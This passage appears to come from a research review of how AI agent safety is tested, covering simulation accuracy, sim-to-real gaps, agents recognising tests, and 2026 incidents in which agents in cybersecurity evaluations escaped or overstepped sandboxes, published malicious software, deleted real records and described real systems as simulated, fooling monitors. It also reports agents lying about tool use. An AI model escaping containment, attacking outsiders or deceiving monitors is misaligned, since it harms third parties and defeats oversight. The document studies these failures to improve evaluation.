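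The simulation's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change in one category, but less accurate in another. The rate at which the system lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. The rate of "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, rose from 11 to 35.2 per 100,000, but the simulation forecast a fall to 1.7. That forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

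(The statistics went through some revision. The team improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 came out but before anyone on the study looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected a transcription error that had flattered their method, and they don't treat the favourable result against Challenging Prompts, with p = 0.047, as confirmatory.)

#### Where the error came from

A forecast of this kind can fail in two ways. People may bring different conversations to the new system, or the system may behave differently in simulation than in production, even in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues separate these errors with one extra run. For the forecast, GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 (written 5.4→5.2). After release, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment (5.4→5.4).

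- Comparing 5.4→5.4 with the real GPT-5.4 rate gives the environment-fidelity error. The system and the conversations' source are the same, so any difference comes from the machinery of the simulation.
- Comparing 5.4→5.2 with 5.4→5.4 gives the prefix error, named after the opening part of the conversation. The system and the machinery are the same, and only the source of the conversations differs.

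The total error is the product of the two ratios. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the 5.4→5.4 run gives 10, and the forecast was 5. The environment made the forecast four times too low and the older conversations halved it again, so the total error is a factor of eight. If the forecast had been 20, the two errors would have partly cancelled, leaving a factor of two, so the total error can look reasonable even when the simulation is poor.

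The largest prediction errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and deployment. With a perfect simulation environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their simulation generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking is a misuse of a tool, so its frequency plausibly depends on details of how the system accesses that tool. User requests change less than those details do from one release to the next.

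This diagnosis needs real traffic from the new system, so it comes too late to inform the release decision. But before release, a developer could run the same check on the system already in service, by having it answer its own past conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. A large gap would warn the developer that the simulation may be inaccurate before they relied on it for the new system.

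Even a perfect simulation would often miss rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The study's claim about new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 covered only those that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. The study also excluded business customers, software that calls the system directly and conversations with attached files.

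Outside auditors can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's data. Forecasts that started from WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic.

#### Simulating an agent's tools

Rerunning a conversation is much harder if the system is an agent. Its next step may depend on the contents of a repository or the response from a server, and using live repositories and servers in a test is too risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI system simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

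The tool simulator could draw on four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge built on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one simulated. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

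This is an impressive improvement, but the judge assessed whether the responses looked real, and a safety case also needs the consequences to be right. The dummy payment service that accepts every request would look normal to such a judge, since real payment services accept most requests too. The simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, so it could share blind spots with the judge, and the team tuned the two against each other over eight rounds. Better evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulated and real sessions.

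### What other tests of tool-using agents have found

Using one language model to imitate another's tools goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks. The rest were false alarms. Zhan and colleagues point out that this check covers only whether failures in simulation are plausible in reality, whereas false clearance concerns the passes. The figure therefore doesn't show how many real dangers a simulator misses, which could be most of them even if every alarm were justified.

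Li and colleagues also ran twelve AI systems on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked them in the same order. Benchmarks with more realistic environments tended to record more unsafe behaviour. This gives developers a reason to distrust a clean result from a crude environment, though it doesn't prove that tests in crude environments miss problems, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks.

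Roboticists have long dealt with the same problem, which they call the "sim-to-real gap". *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who build AI agents should borrow their methods. The paper defines the gap for an agent π as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), its score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. A positive gap means the simulation overstated the agent's real performance. The paper traces the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and how its success is scored.

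The paper's worked example concerns language. An agent may understand a request in Chinese and choose the right tool, but then fill in a field in Chinese when the software accepts only English. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open system from China, rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. A company that tested only in English would have picked Qwen3-Next-80B, which did far worse in Chinese.

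*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as *When Simulation Lies*) measured all four kinds of difference. It added 22 kinds of problem, each traced to a bug report or an earlier study, to 199 tasks from existing benchmarks. Across 21 AI systems, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while duplicate or confusingly similar tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20. Tool calls that failed with an error, such as a timeout, lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and misleading information about a tool's price or speed lowered it by about 40. When given such misleading information, agents often chose a tool because its name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even when its description contradicted this.

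Larger systems did not reliably cope better. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool beat the 8-billion version on the clean tasks but lost more accuracy both when calls failed and when descriptions were misleading. A company that chose between them by clean score would have missed these larger losses. The test included no open system above 32 billion parameters and only one closed system, OpenAI's o4-mini, so the sizes of these drops may not apply to the much stronger agents that companies now deploy.

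The researchers also made the first tool call fail in every run of that test, so the 30-point drop is the loss once a fault has occurred, and the figures are not deployment failure rates. If such a fault occurred in only 2 per cent of real tasks, the average loss would be about 0.6 points.

Another problem with using this benchmark as safety evidence is that it gives full credit to an agent that tries the correct tool again after a failed call. Retrying is right for many services, but on the software company's live payment service it can bill the customer twice. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small agent on tasks with deliberately varied faults, a technique roboticists call domain randomisation. The agent recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy lost to failed calls, even though its training had included none. The researchers attribute this to more persistent retrying, which might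 cause more double billing on the payment service.

Some simulators imitate people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people playing the customers in 165 customer-service tasks with 31 AI systems in the same role. It found that the simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with real people.

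*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent bias on the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Using simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI system played the customer. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

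Results from simulated tools can be close to those from real ones. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared how often agents invented tool results with simulated and real tools on 320 matched tasks. Pooled over four systems, the rates differed by only 2.2 percentage points, well within the study's 10-point equivalence margin. For GPT-4.1 alone, the difference was 8.8 points, and the study did not establish equivalence.

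*Gecko* (2026) had an AI judge decide from the record of a task whether the agent had succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7 per cent of successes when the tools were real and 91.3 per cent when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5 per cent of failures in both cases. This is reassuring about the simulated tools, but the judge still passed one failed task in eight even with real tools.

Developers can check a simulated tool directly if they have records of the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them failures. For each interaction, it rebuilt the app's state just before the call, gave that state to the simulator, and compared the simulator's response with the recorded one. Without the rebuilt state, a difference in the starting data could be mistaken for an error in the simulated tool.

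Some deployment conditions are hard to reproduce in a test environment. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phones, explains that many commercial apps detect emulators and won't run properly on them. Emulators also rarely reproduce expired logins, payment checks and checks that the user is human. The developers therefore used physical phones for those apps and kept sandboxes for apps that behaved the same there as on a phone.

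### What a simulator should have to show first

These comparisons all needed access to the real environment or good records of it. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, ask what a simulator should have to demonstrate before anyone counts its verdicts as evidence. They have in mind a new kind of driving simulator that learns from video to generate what happens next. (Their term for it is "world model", but it is a simulator that runs, unlike the written descriptions in a safety case.)

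Engineers can check a conventional simulator's equations and sensor models against physics or recorded data, but a learned simulator has no such parts to check. It is also trained mostly on the actions of ordinary human drivers. If the driving system under test does something those drivers almost never did, such as braking hard in the middle of a bend, the simulator has little data from which to predict the result. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is worst for unusual actions, which are the most important ones to explore in a safety test.

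They propose a ladder of five levels, each of which requires the one below:

- L0, generation quality. The simulated world looks realistic and stays coherent. This supports no claim about safety.
- L1, action-robust. The world responds to what the driving system does, so that turning left and turning right lead to different futures. Those futures may still be wrong.
- L2, envelope-declared. The developer states the conditions, and the length of simulated time, within which the responses match reality. The simulator has to detect anything outside those limits and refuse to give a verdict.
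- L3, failure-attributable. When something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, the developer can tell whether the simulator or the driving system was at fault. This takes data on real failures.
- L4, verdict-transfer-validated. Within the limits, measurements show that results in simulation predict results in reality. Only here does a verdict count as assurance evidence.

The researchers tried the lower levels, stopping partway through L2, on two learned simulators, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, using 400 driving clips. Vista's video was closer to real footage on two standard measures of visual quality. But Epona followed the commanded manoeuvre in 54 per cent of clips and Vista in only 33 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Epona's simulated car also stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for an average of 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's.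 Two simulators are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a simulator with more realistic video can be a worse test.

The ladder fits the software company's sandbox quite well. A copy with realistic files and customer names reaches L0, and if a deleted table stays deleted for the rest of the run, it reaches L1. The dummy payment service fails at L2 because it reports success when the agent does something whose real consequences the sandbox can't represent. It should stop the run or mark it as unsupported. To reach L3, the company would have to be able to tell, when a deployed edit breaks something, whether the agent made a bad decision or the sandbox tests gave misleading results.

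L4 is less demanding than it sounds because Oefinger and colleagues ask only for a correlation, which can be high even when some predictions are far off. Across 60 forecasts, the rates predicted by Williams and colleagues had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, yet the same method underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. A simulator can rank a hundred agents correctly and still clear several that are unsafe. The false clearance risk, measured separately for each property, is closer to what a safety case needs. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their levels are sufficient or in the right order.

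Much of the ladder comes from older engineering practice. In verification, validation and accreditation, the established procedure for safety-critical simulators, engineers check that a simulator works as designed and represents reality well enough, and a responsible body then accepts it for one declared use. By that standard, a sandbox good enough for measuring whether an agent finishes its tasks would need separate approval for measuring whether the agent destroys data. The requirement to declare limits comes from standards for automated driving, including SOTIF, an international standard that treats conditions outside a system's declared limits as a source of risk. The older procedures rely on comparing the simulator with an independent reality, which Oefinger and colleagues think learned simulators lack.

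Developers of coding agents could mostly apply the older procedure now, because the sandbox runs real software and they own the live system it copies. The AI systems that simulate the sandbox's tools and users are closer to the learned driving simulators and need the stricter treatment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, add that an evaluation by such a simulator is worth little unless the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions that system will work in.

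Singh and colleagues propose that when evidence varies in quality, a deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. Under this rule, the software company's claim about customer data would remain unsupported until the company compared the sandbox with the live system, even if it had thousands of clean runs and excellent logs. If the evidence were averaged instead, those runs and logs could make up for the missing comparison.

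The company can safely make part of this comparison. It could have the agent create and delete a scratch table in both the sandbox and the live system, or send the payment service a request for a trivial sum from the company's own account, and count how often an action that passes in the sandbox fails on the live system. Zhan and colleagues took this approach when they measured lamps because they couldn't safely measure heaters. The company would still have to argue that the sandbox is as accurate about deleting customer records as it is about deleting scratch tables.

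## What happens when evaluators or agents are mistaken about the environment?

Comparing a sandbox with the live system only helps if the engineers know which one the agent is acting on. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Each of the three had relied on a false assumption about its test. In Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents, the agents also misdescribed their surroundings, often calling real systems simulated. Such mistakes by agents matter even in a test that harms nobody, because the agents may behave differently in deployment.

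### Three false assumptions

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means retrieving a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's network. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but there was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers the three incidents the company found first, attributes the error to a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the environments. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. (The same contractor built the environments in all four incidents, so this was also a common-mode failure.)

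The consequences were serious. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it in the hour before the registry removed it. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes other ways the environments differed from what the evaluators had assumed. One target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on it. One fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to stop. The stop command didn't work because of a fault in the test software, and the agent tried to stop seven more times during the run.

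OpenAI's incident had a different cause. The test environment really was isolated, and the mistake was to assume that the isolation would hold against OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

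UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven AI systems. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

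The institute made a false assumption about what agents would do with the access, although it had described its sandbox accurately and no agent escaped from it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier systems and did not reconsider quickly enough as agents became more capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its limits, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

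| Incident | What the evaluators assumed | What was wrong | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four | The environment had no internet connection | A configuration error had left one open | Testing the connection before each run |
| OpenAI's | The isolation would hold | It had a flaw that nobody knew about | Having an equally capable agent attack the sandbox first, under supervision |
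| UK AISI's | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | Some used it against outsiders | Reconsidering the permission for each new agent, and monitoring runs live |

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It reasoned that the prompts had ruled out internet access, so the agents could reasonably take real systems for part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three systems, an unreleased research system, had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real.

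The review was incomplete. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The review had started from the runs Anthropic believed were exposed, so it depended on the same kind of belief about the environment that had just proved false.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

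By September, Anthropic had also changed its explanation and thought the incidents showed two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which agents interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. But even without being asked, Mythos 5 described what it saw as being part of the simulation for 72 per cent of its actions.

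The encouraging result about the research system did not replicate well either. When Anthropic reran that system from the point where it had stopped, only 5.5 per cent of reruns stopped within the next 10 actions. If every 10 actions had the same independent chance of stopping the agent, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of stopping within 300 actions, but it could do a great deal of damage first. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the agent might never stop.

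Anthropic concedes that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because the evidence for them was what Claude had said. It still thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the false statement in the prompts may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. If so, one misunderstanding weakened both the containment and the agent's own judgement about when to stop. A safety case that treated these two protections as independent would have overstated how safe the test was.

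There is still no outside verdict on the incidents. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate them, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, gives METR's view of a different document and is based on that document alone. METR has also checked its own tests, and it reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

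### Would better information have stopped the agents?

If an agent attacks a real system because it thinks the system is simulated, correcting that mistake should stop the attack. Anthropic tested this by replaying the records of three incidents up to a chosen point, editing the evidence the agent saw, and letting it continue. The three AI systems reacted differently from one another.

The research system's behaviour depended on whether it took its target to be real. It always stopped when researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they inserted a statement that it was a simulation.

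Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When given further evidence that the company was real, the agent still acted against it in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent before. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading of pages and data. A prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

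Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. In replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. It acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but still went ahead in about 45 per cent, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

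Reminders about the limits of the task also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A rule that restrains an agent in a short test may therefore not restrain it hours into a task.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran similar experiments on the worst case from UK AISI's tests. During a long task, the software periodically condenses the agent's past work into a summary, which the agent then works from. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary to indicate that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. An AI system without internet access then simulated responses to whatever the agent did next.

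With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven systems in this experiment frequently attacked even when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

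The size of this gap depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three systems. The replays also started in the middle of an attack, which may have made the agent more likely to continue. Even so, an agent's answers about its environment are poor evidence of what it will do there. A developer who wants to claim that an agent won't attack real systems needs to observe its actions.

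An agent's account of its surroundings can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact AI monitors on the record of Mythos 5's incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because the agent's reasoning described everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. But hiding the reasoning would not always help, since the same monitor caught the research system's attack only because that system had written about the harm it was doing.

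If a monitor relies on the agent's mistaken view of the environment, it doesn't provide an independent check. This weakens Anthropic's earlier argument about Opus 4.6, which relied heavily on monitoring. Anthropic has since built live monitors specifically to detect attempts to escape a sandbox, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

### What the replication shows

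Since seven runs are too few to measure how often agents behave like this, Anthropic simulated the incidents. An AI auditor gave Claude a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Out of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. These actions included deceiving a person, faking an identity and breaking into an outsider's system, all within the simulation.

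Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor actively tries to provoke misbehaviour. It also notes that nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions arise together in real work, and that the ranking of the systems may depend on details of the auditor. The ranking did vary between scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 27 per cent of these runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. But in a set of coding tasks, it tried to leave its sandbox in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

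The hardest problem is that an agent is right when it concludes that it is in a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent described the situation as fake in some way. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but believed the people it met were bots or actors. An AI system had written messages from those people, and some of them may have sounded AI-written.

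A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *w* be the share of runs in which an agent thinks it is in a simulation, *a* its rate of harmful action when it thinks so, and *b* its rate otherwise:

overall rate = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

In the replication, the agent caused no severe harm in runs where it treated both the systems and the people as real. Suppose *b* is therefore zero and *a* is 50 per cent. If the agent wrongly thinks it is in a simulation in one of every 1,000 deployed runs, the rate of severe harm in deployment is 0.05 per cent. If it thinks so in 90 per cent of them, as it might in a cybersecurity exercise with a false prompt, the rate is 45 per cent. A developer can't learn from the replication which rate is closer to the truth, because that depends on how often the agent will be wrong in deployment.

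The incidents show how much the rate can vary with the circumstances. Anthropic's first review found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in UK AISI's tests. The two figures cover different mixtures of systems and tasks, so we can learn little about any one system by comparing them directly. Neither is a good estimate for ordinary use.

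Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the agent says that its surroundings are simulated. They advise developers not to dismiss the behaviour on the grounds that the agent knew nobody would get hurt, partly because some systems also say that they are in a simulation when they are deployed. Mythos 5 said this while it was on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage the mistake, because many training environments are simulations and an agent may have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying that its environment was simulated, which was true in those episodes.

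### How often agents recognise a test

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts of misbehaviour started from real conversations, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test or real use. They also used monitors to search the original system's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the work.

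| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The system's reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The system's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The tests included mathematics questions, public and private coding tasks, and attempts to provoke scheming. The copies often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

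If an agent recognises nearly 100 per cent of tests, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs but recognises 98.9 per cent of them as tests. Only 11 runs then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Even if those runs are independent, 11 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 24 per cent. This is close to a worst case, because a system that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The system stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in at most 26.8 per cent of alignment-test samples. But reasoning can omit things that affect behaviour, so this lower figure may be too low.

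A developer can't use a fixed adjustment to correct for an agent's suspicions about its environment, because different suspicions change its behaviour in different directions. An agent seems more likely to attack if it thinks its victims are simulated, and generally less likely to if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the second effect partly explains why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude systems in their experiments. A low attack rate could therefore mean that an agent is safer or that it is better at recognising alignment tests.

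At these recognition rates, an agent that handled a million real conversations and 1,000 tests would also label about 53,800 real conversations as tests. About 98 per cent of the conversations it labelled as tests would be real. Williams and colleagues found that most such false alarms were harmless situations, such as people trying out the system or asking for help with schoolwork. But an agent that became careless whenever it labelled a conversation as a test would still be careless with many real users.

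### Which remedies help

Under Anthropic's new rules, evaluators should confirm before a test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution within its limits. They should also have the agent look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the test, a live monitor should end any run that goes out of scope. These measures address the errors behind Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents fairly directly. They offer less protection against a flaw like the one in OpenAI's sandbox, since a supervised search may not find it.

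Anthropic also changed its advice on prompts and now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the evaluators are wrong about the environment. If the software company's engineers tell their coding agent that the test copy contains no working passwords when it does contain one, they give the agent a reason to think that using it is harmless. A rule against using any password it finds would apply whether or not the password works. The replays of Mythos 5 suggest that the engineers may need to repeat the rule during a long task.

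Isolating a sandbox further can make it easier for an agent to recognise. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with very restricted network access and asked it to find out why it was there. It identified the institute, inferred a staff member's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Each time the researchers hid more information, the agent found another way to recover it. They warn that removing more detail may not help, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test. Since the agent was asked to investigate, the experiment shows what an agent can discover but doesn't measure how often agents investigate unprompted.

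More realistic tests would reduce this problem and fill gaps in coverage. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested agents on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It now includes one in its standard pre-release checks, and is adapting others to cover runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents. But tests will have to become more realistic as agents get better at recognising simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If that pattern continues, the most capable agents will be the hardest to test this way.

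Tests built from real conversations are much harder for models to recognize as tests. In the study by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test awareness in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of their production levels. The study tested GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations, so it doesn't show whether a new system would notice that a different one had written the earlier replies. Ordinary conversations also contain few situations like a capture-the-flag exercise with an accidental internet connection. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't establish that the method would still work if AI capabilities suddenly expanded.

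Replaying edited records doesn't depend entirely on convincing the agent that the situation is real. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the evidence about whether it is real and see whether the agent's actions change. Mythos 5 acted much the same until the evidence was unambiguous, so simulation is probably a better guide to how it behaves on real systems than it would be for the research system. The main limitations are that an AI system has to simulate the tools' responses and that the earlier part of the record may influence what the agent does next. The method also needs a suitable record to start from, and Anthropic and UK AISI got theirs from attacks that had already happened.

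## How can the chance that the environment model is wrong be carried into the conclusion?

Engineers can reduce environment-model error, but they can't be sure they have removed all of it. They can allow for any remaining error by estimating how likely the environment model is to be wrong and adding the resulting risk to the risk measured in testing. The arithmetic is easy, but good estimates are hard to find, and some safety engineers would rather list specific doubts and resolve them one by one.

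### A risk that more testing can't reduce

When an expert calculates that a disaster is very unlikely, the answer holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that also covers the case where it isn't. For a safety case that relies on an environment model, the formula becomes:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

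The bar means "given that", and "right" means accurate enough for the claim at hand.

Suppose the software company runs its coding agent 3,000 times in the sandbox and sees no harm to customer data. If the runs are independent and the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5 per cent once *p* passes about 0.1 per cent, so 0.1 per cent per run is the 95 per cent upper bound. Suppose the engineers also think there is a 5 per cent chance that the sandbox lacks something important, and that the agent would then do harm in 2 per cent of real runs. The total is:

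(0.1% × 0.95) + (2% × 0.05) = 0.095% + 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

With ten times as many clean runs, the upper bound falls to 0.01 per cent, but the total falls only to about 0.11 per cent. More sandbox runs can't bring the total below 0.1 per cent, because that much comes from the chance that the sandbox is wrong. Clean runs don't change the engineers' 5 per cent estimate, because a sandbox with no invoicing job gives the same results whether or not the live system has one.

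The sum combines a deliberately pessimistic bound, the 0.1 per cent, with two guesses, the 5 and 2 per cent, so the total is neither a 95 per cent bound nor a best estimate. A common average estimate after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.03 per cent here. Replacing the bound with this estimate gives a total of about 0.13 per cent, three quarters of it from the sandbox's possible flaws. The mixed sum therefore understates how much of the risk comes from the environment model.

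An average also doesn't show how much the harm differs between the two cases. A thousand deployed runs should produce at most about one harmful run if the sandbox is right, but about 20 if it is wrong. A company that could survive one such incident but not 20 needs to consider the second case separately.

The correction matters most when the measured risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, an objection they consider, but a one-in-a-billion risk can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more.

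### How small mismatches add up

The formula treats the environment model as either right or wrong, but a sandbox can also be slightly wrong at every step. Statisticians measure this error by total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of outcomes differs between two environments. If the live payment service reports a false failure once in 1,000 requests and the dummy service never does, the distance for that step is 0.001.

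Let ε be the largest such distance at any step, whatever has happened so far, and let *H* be the number of steps. The probability of any event over the whole task, such as the loss of customer data, then differs between the sandbox and the live system by at most *H*ε. To prove this, we can pair a run in the sandbox with a run in the live system so that their random outcomes agree as often as possible. If the two runs have been identical so far, they differ at the next step with probability at most ε, so the probability that they differ at any point in *H* steps is at most *H*ε. If they never differ, the event happens in both or in neither.

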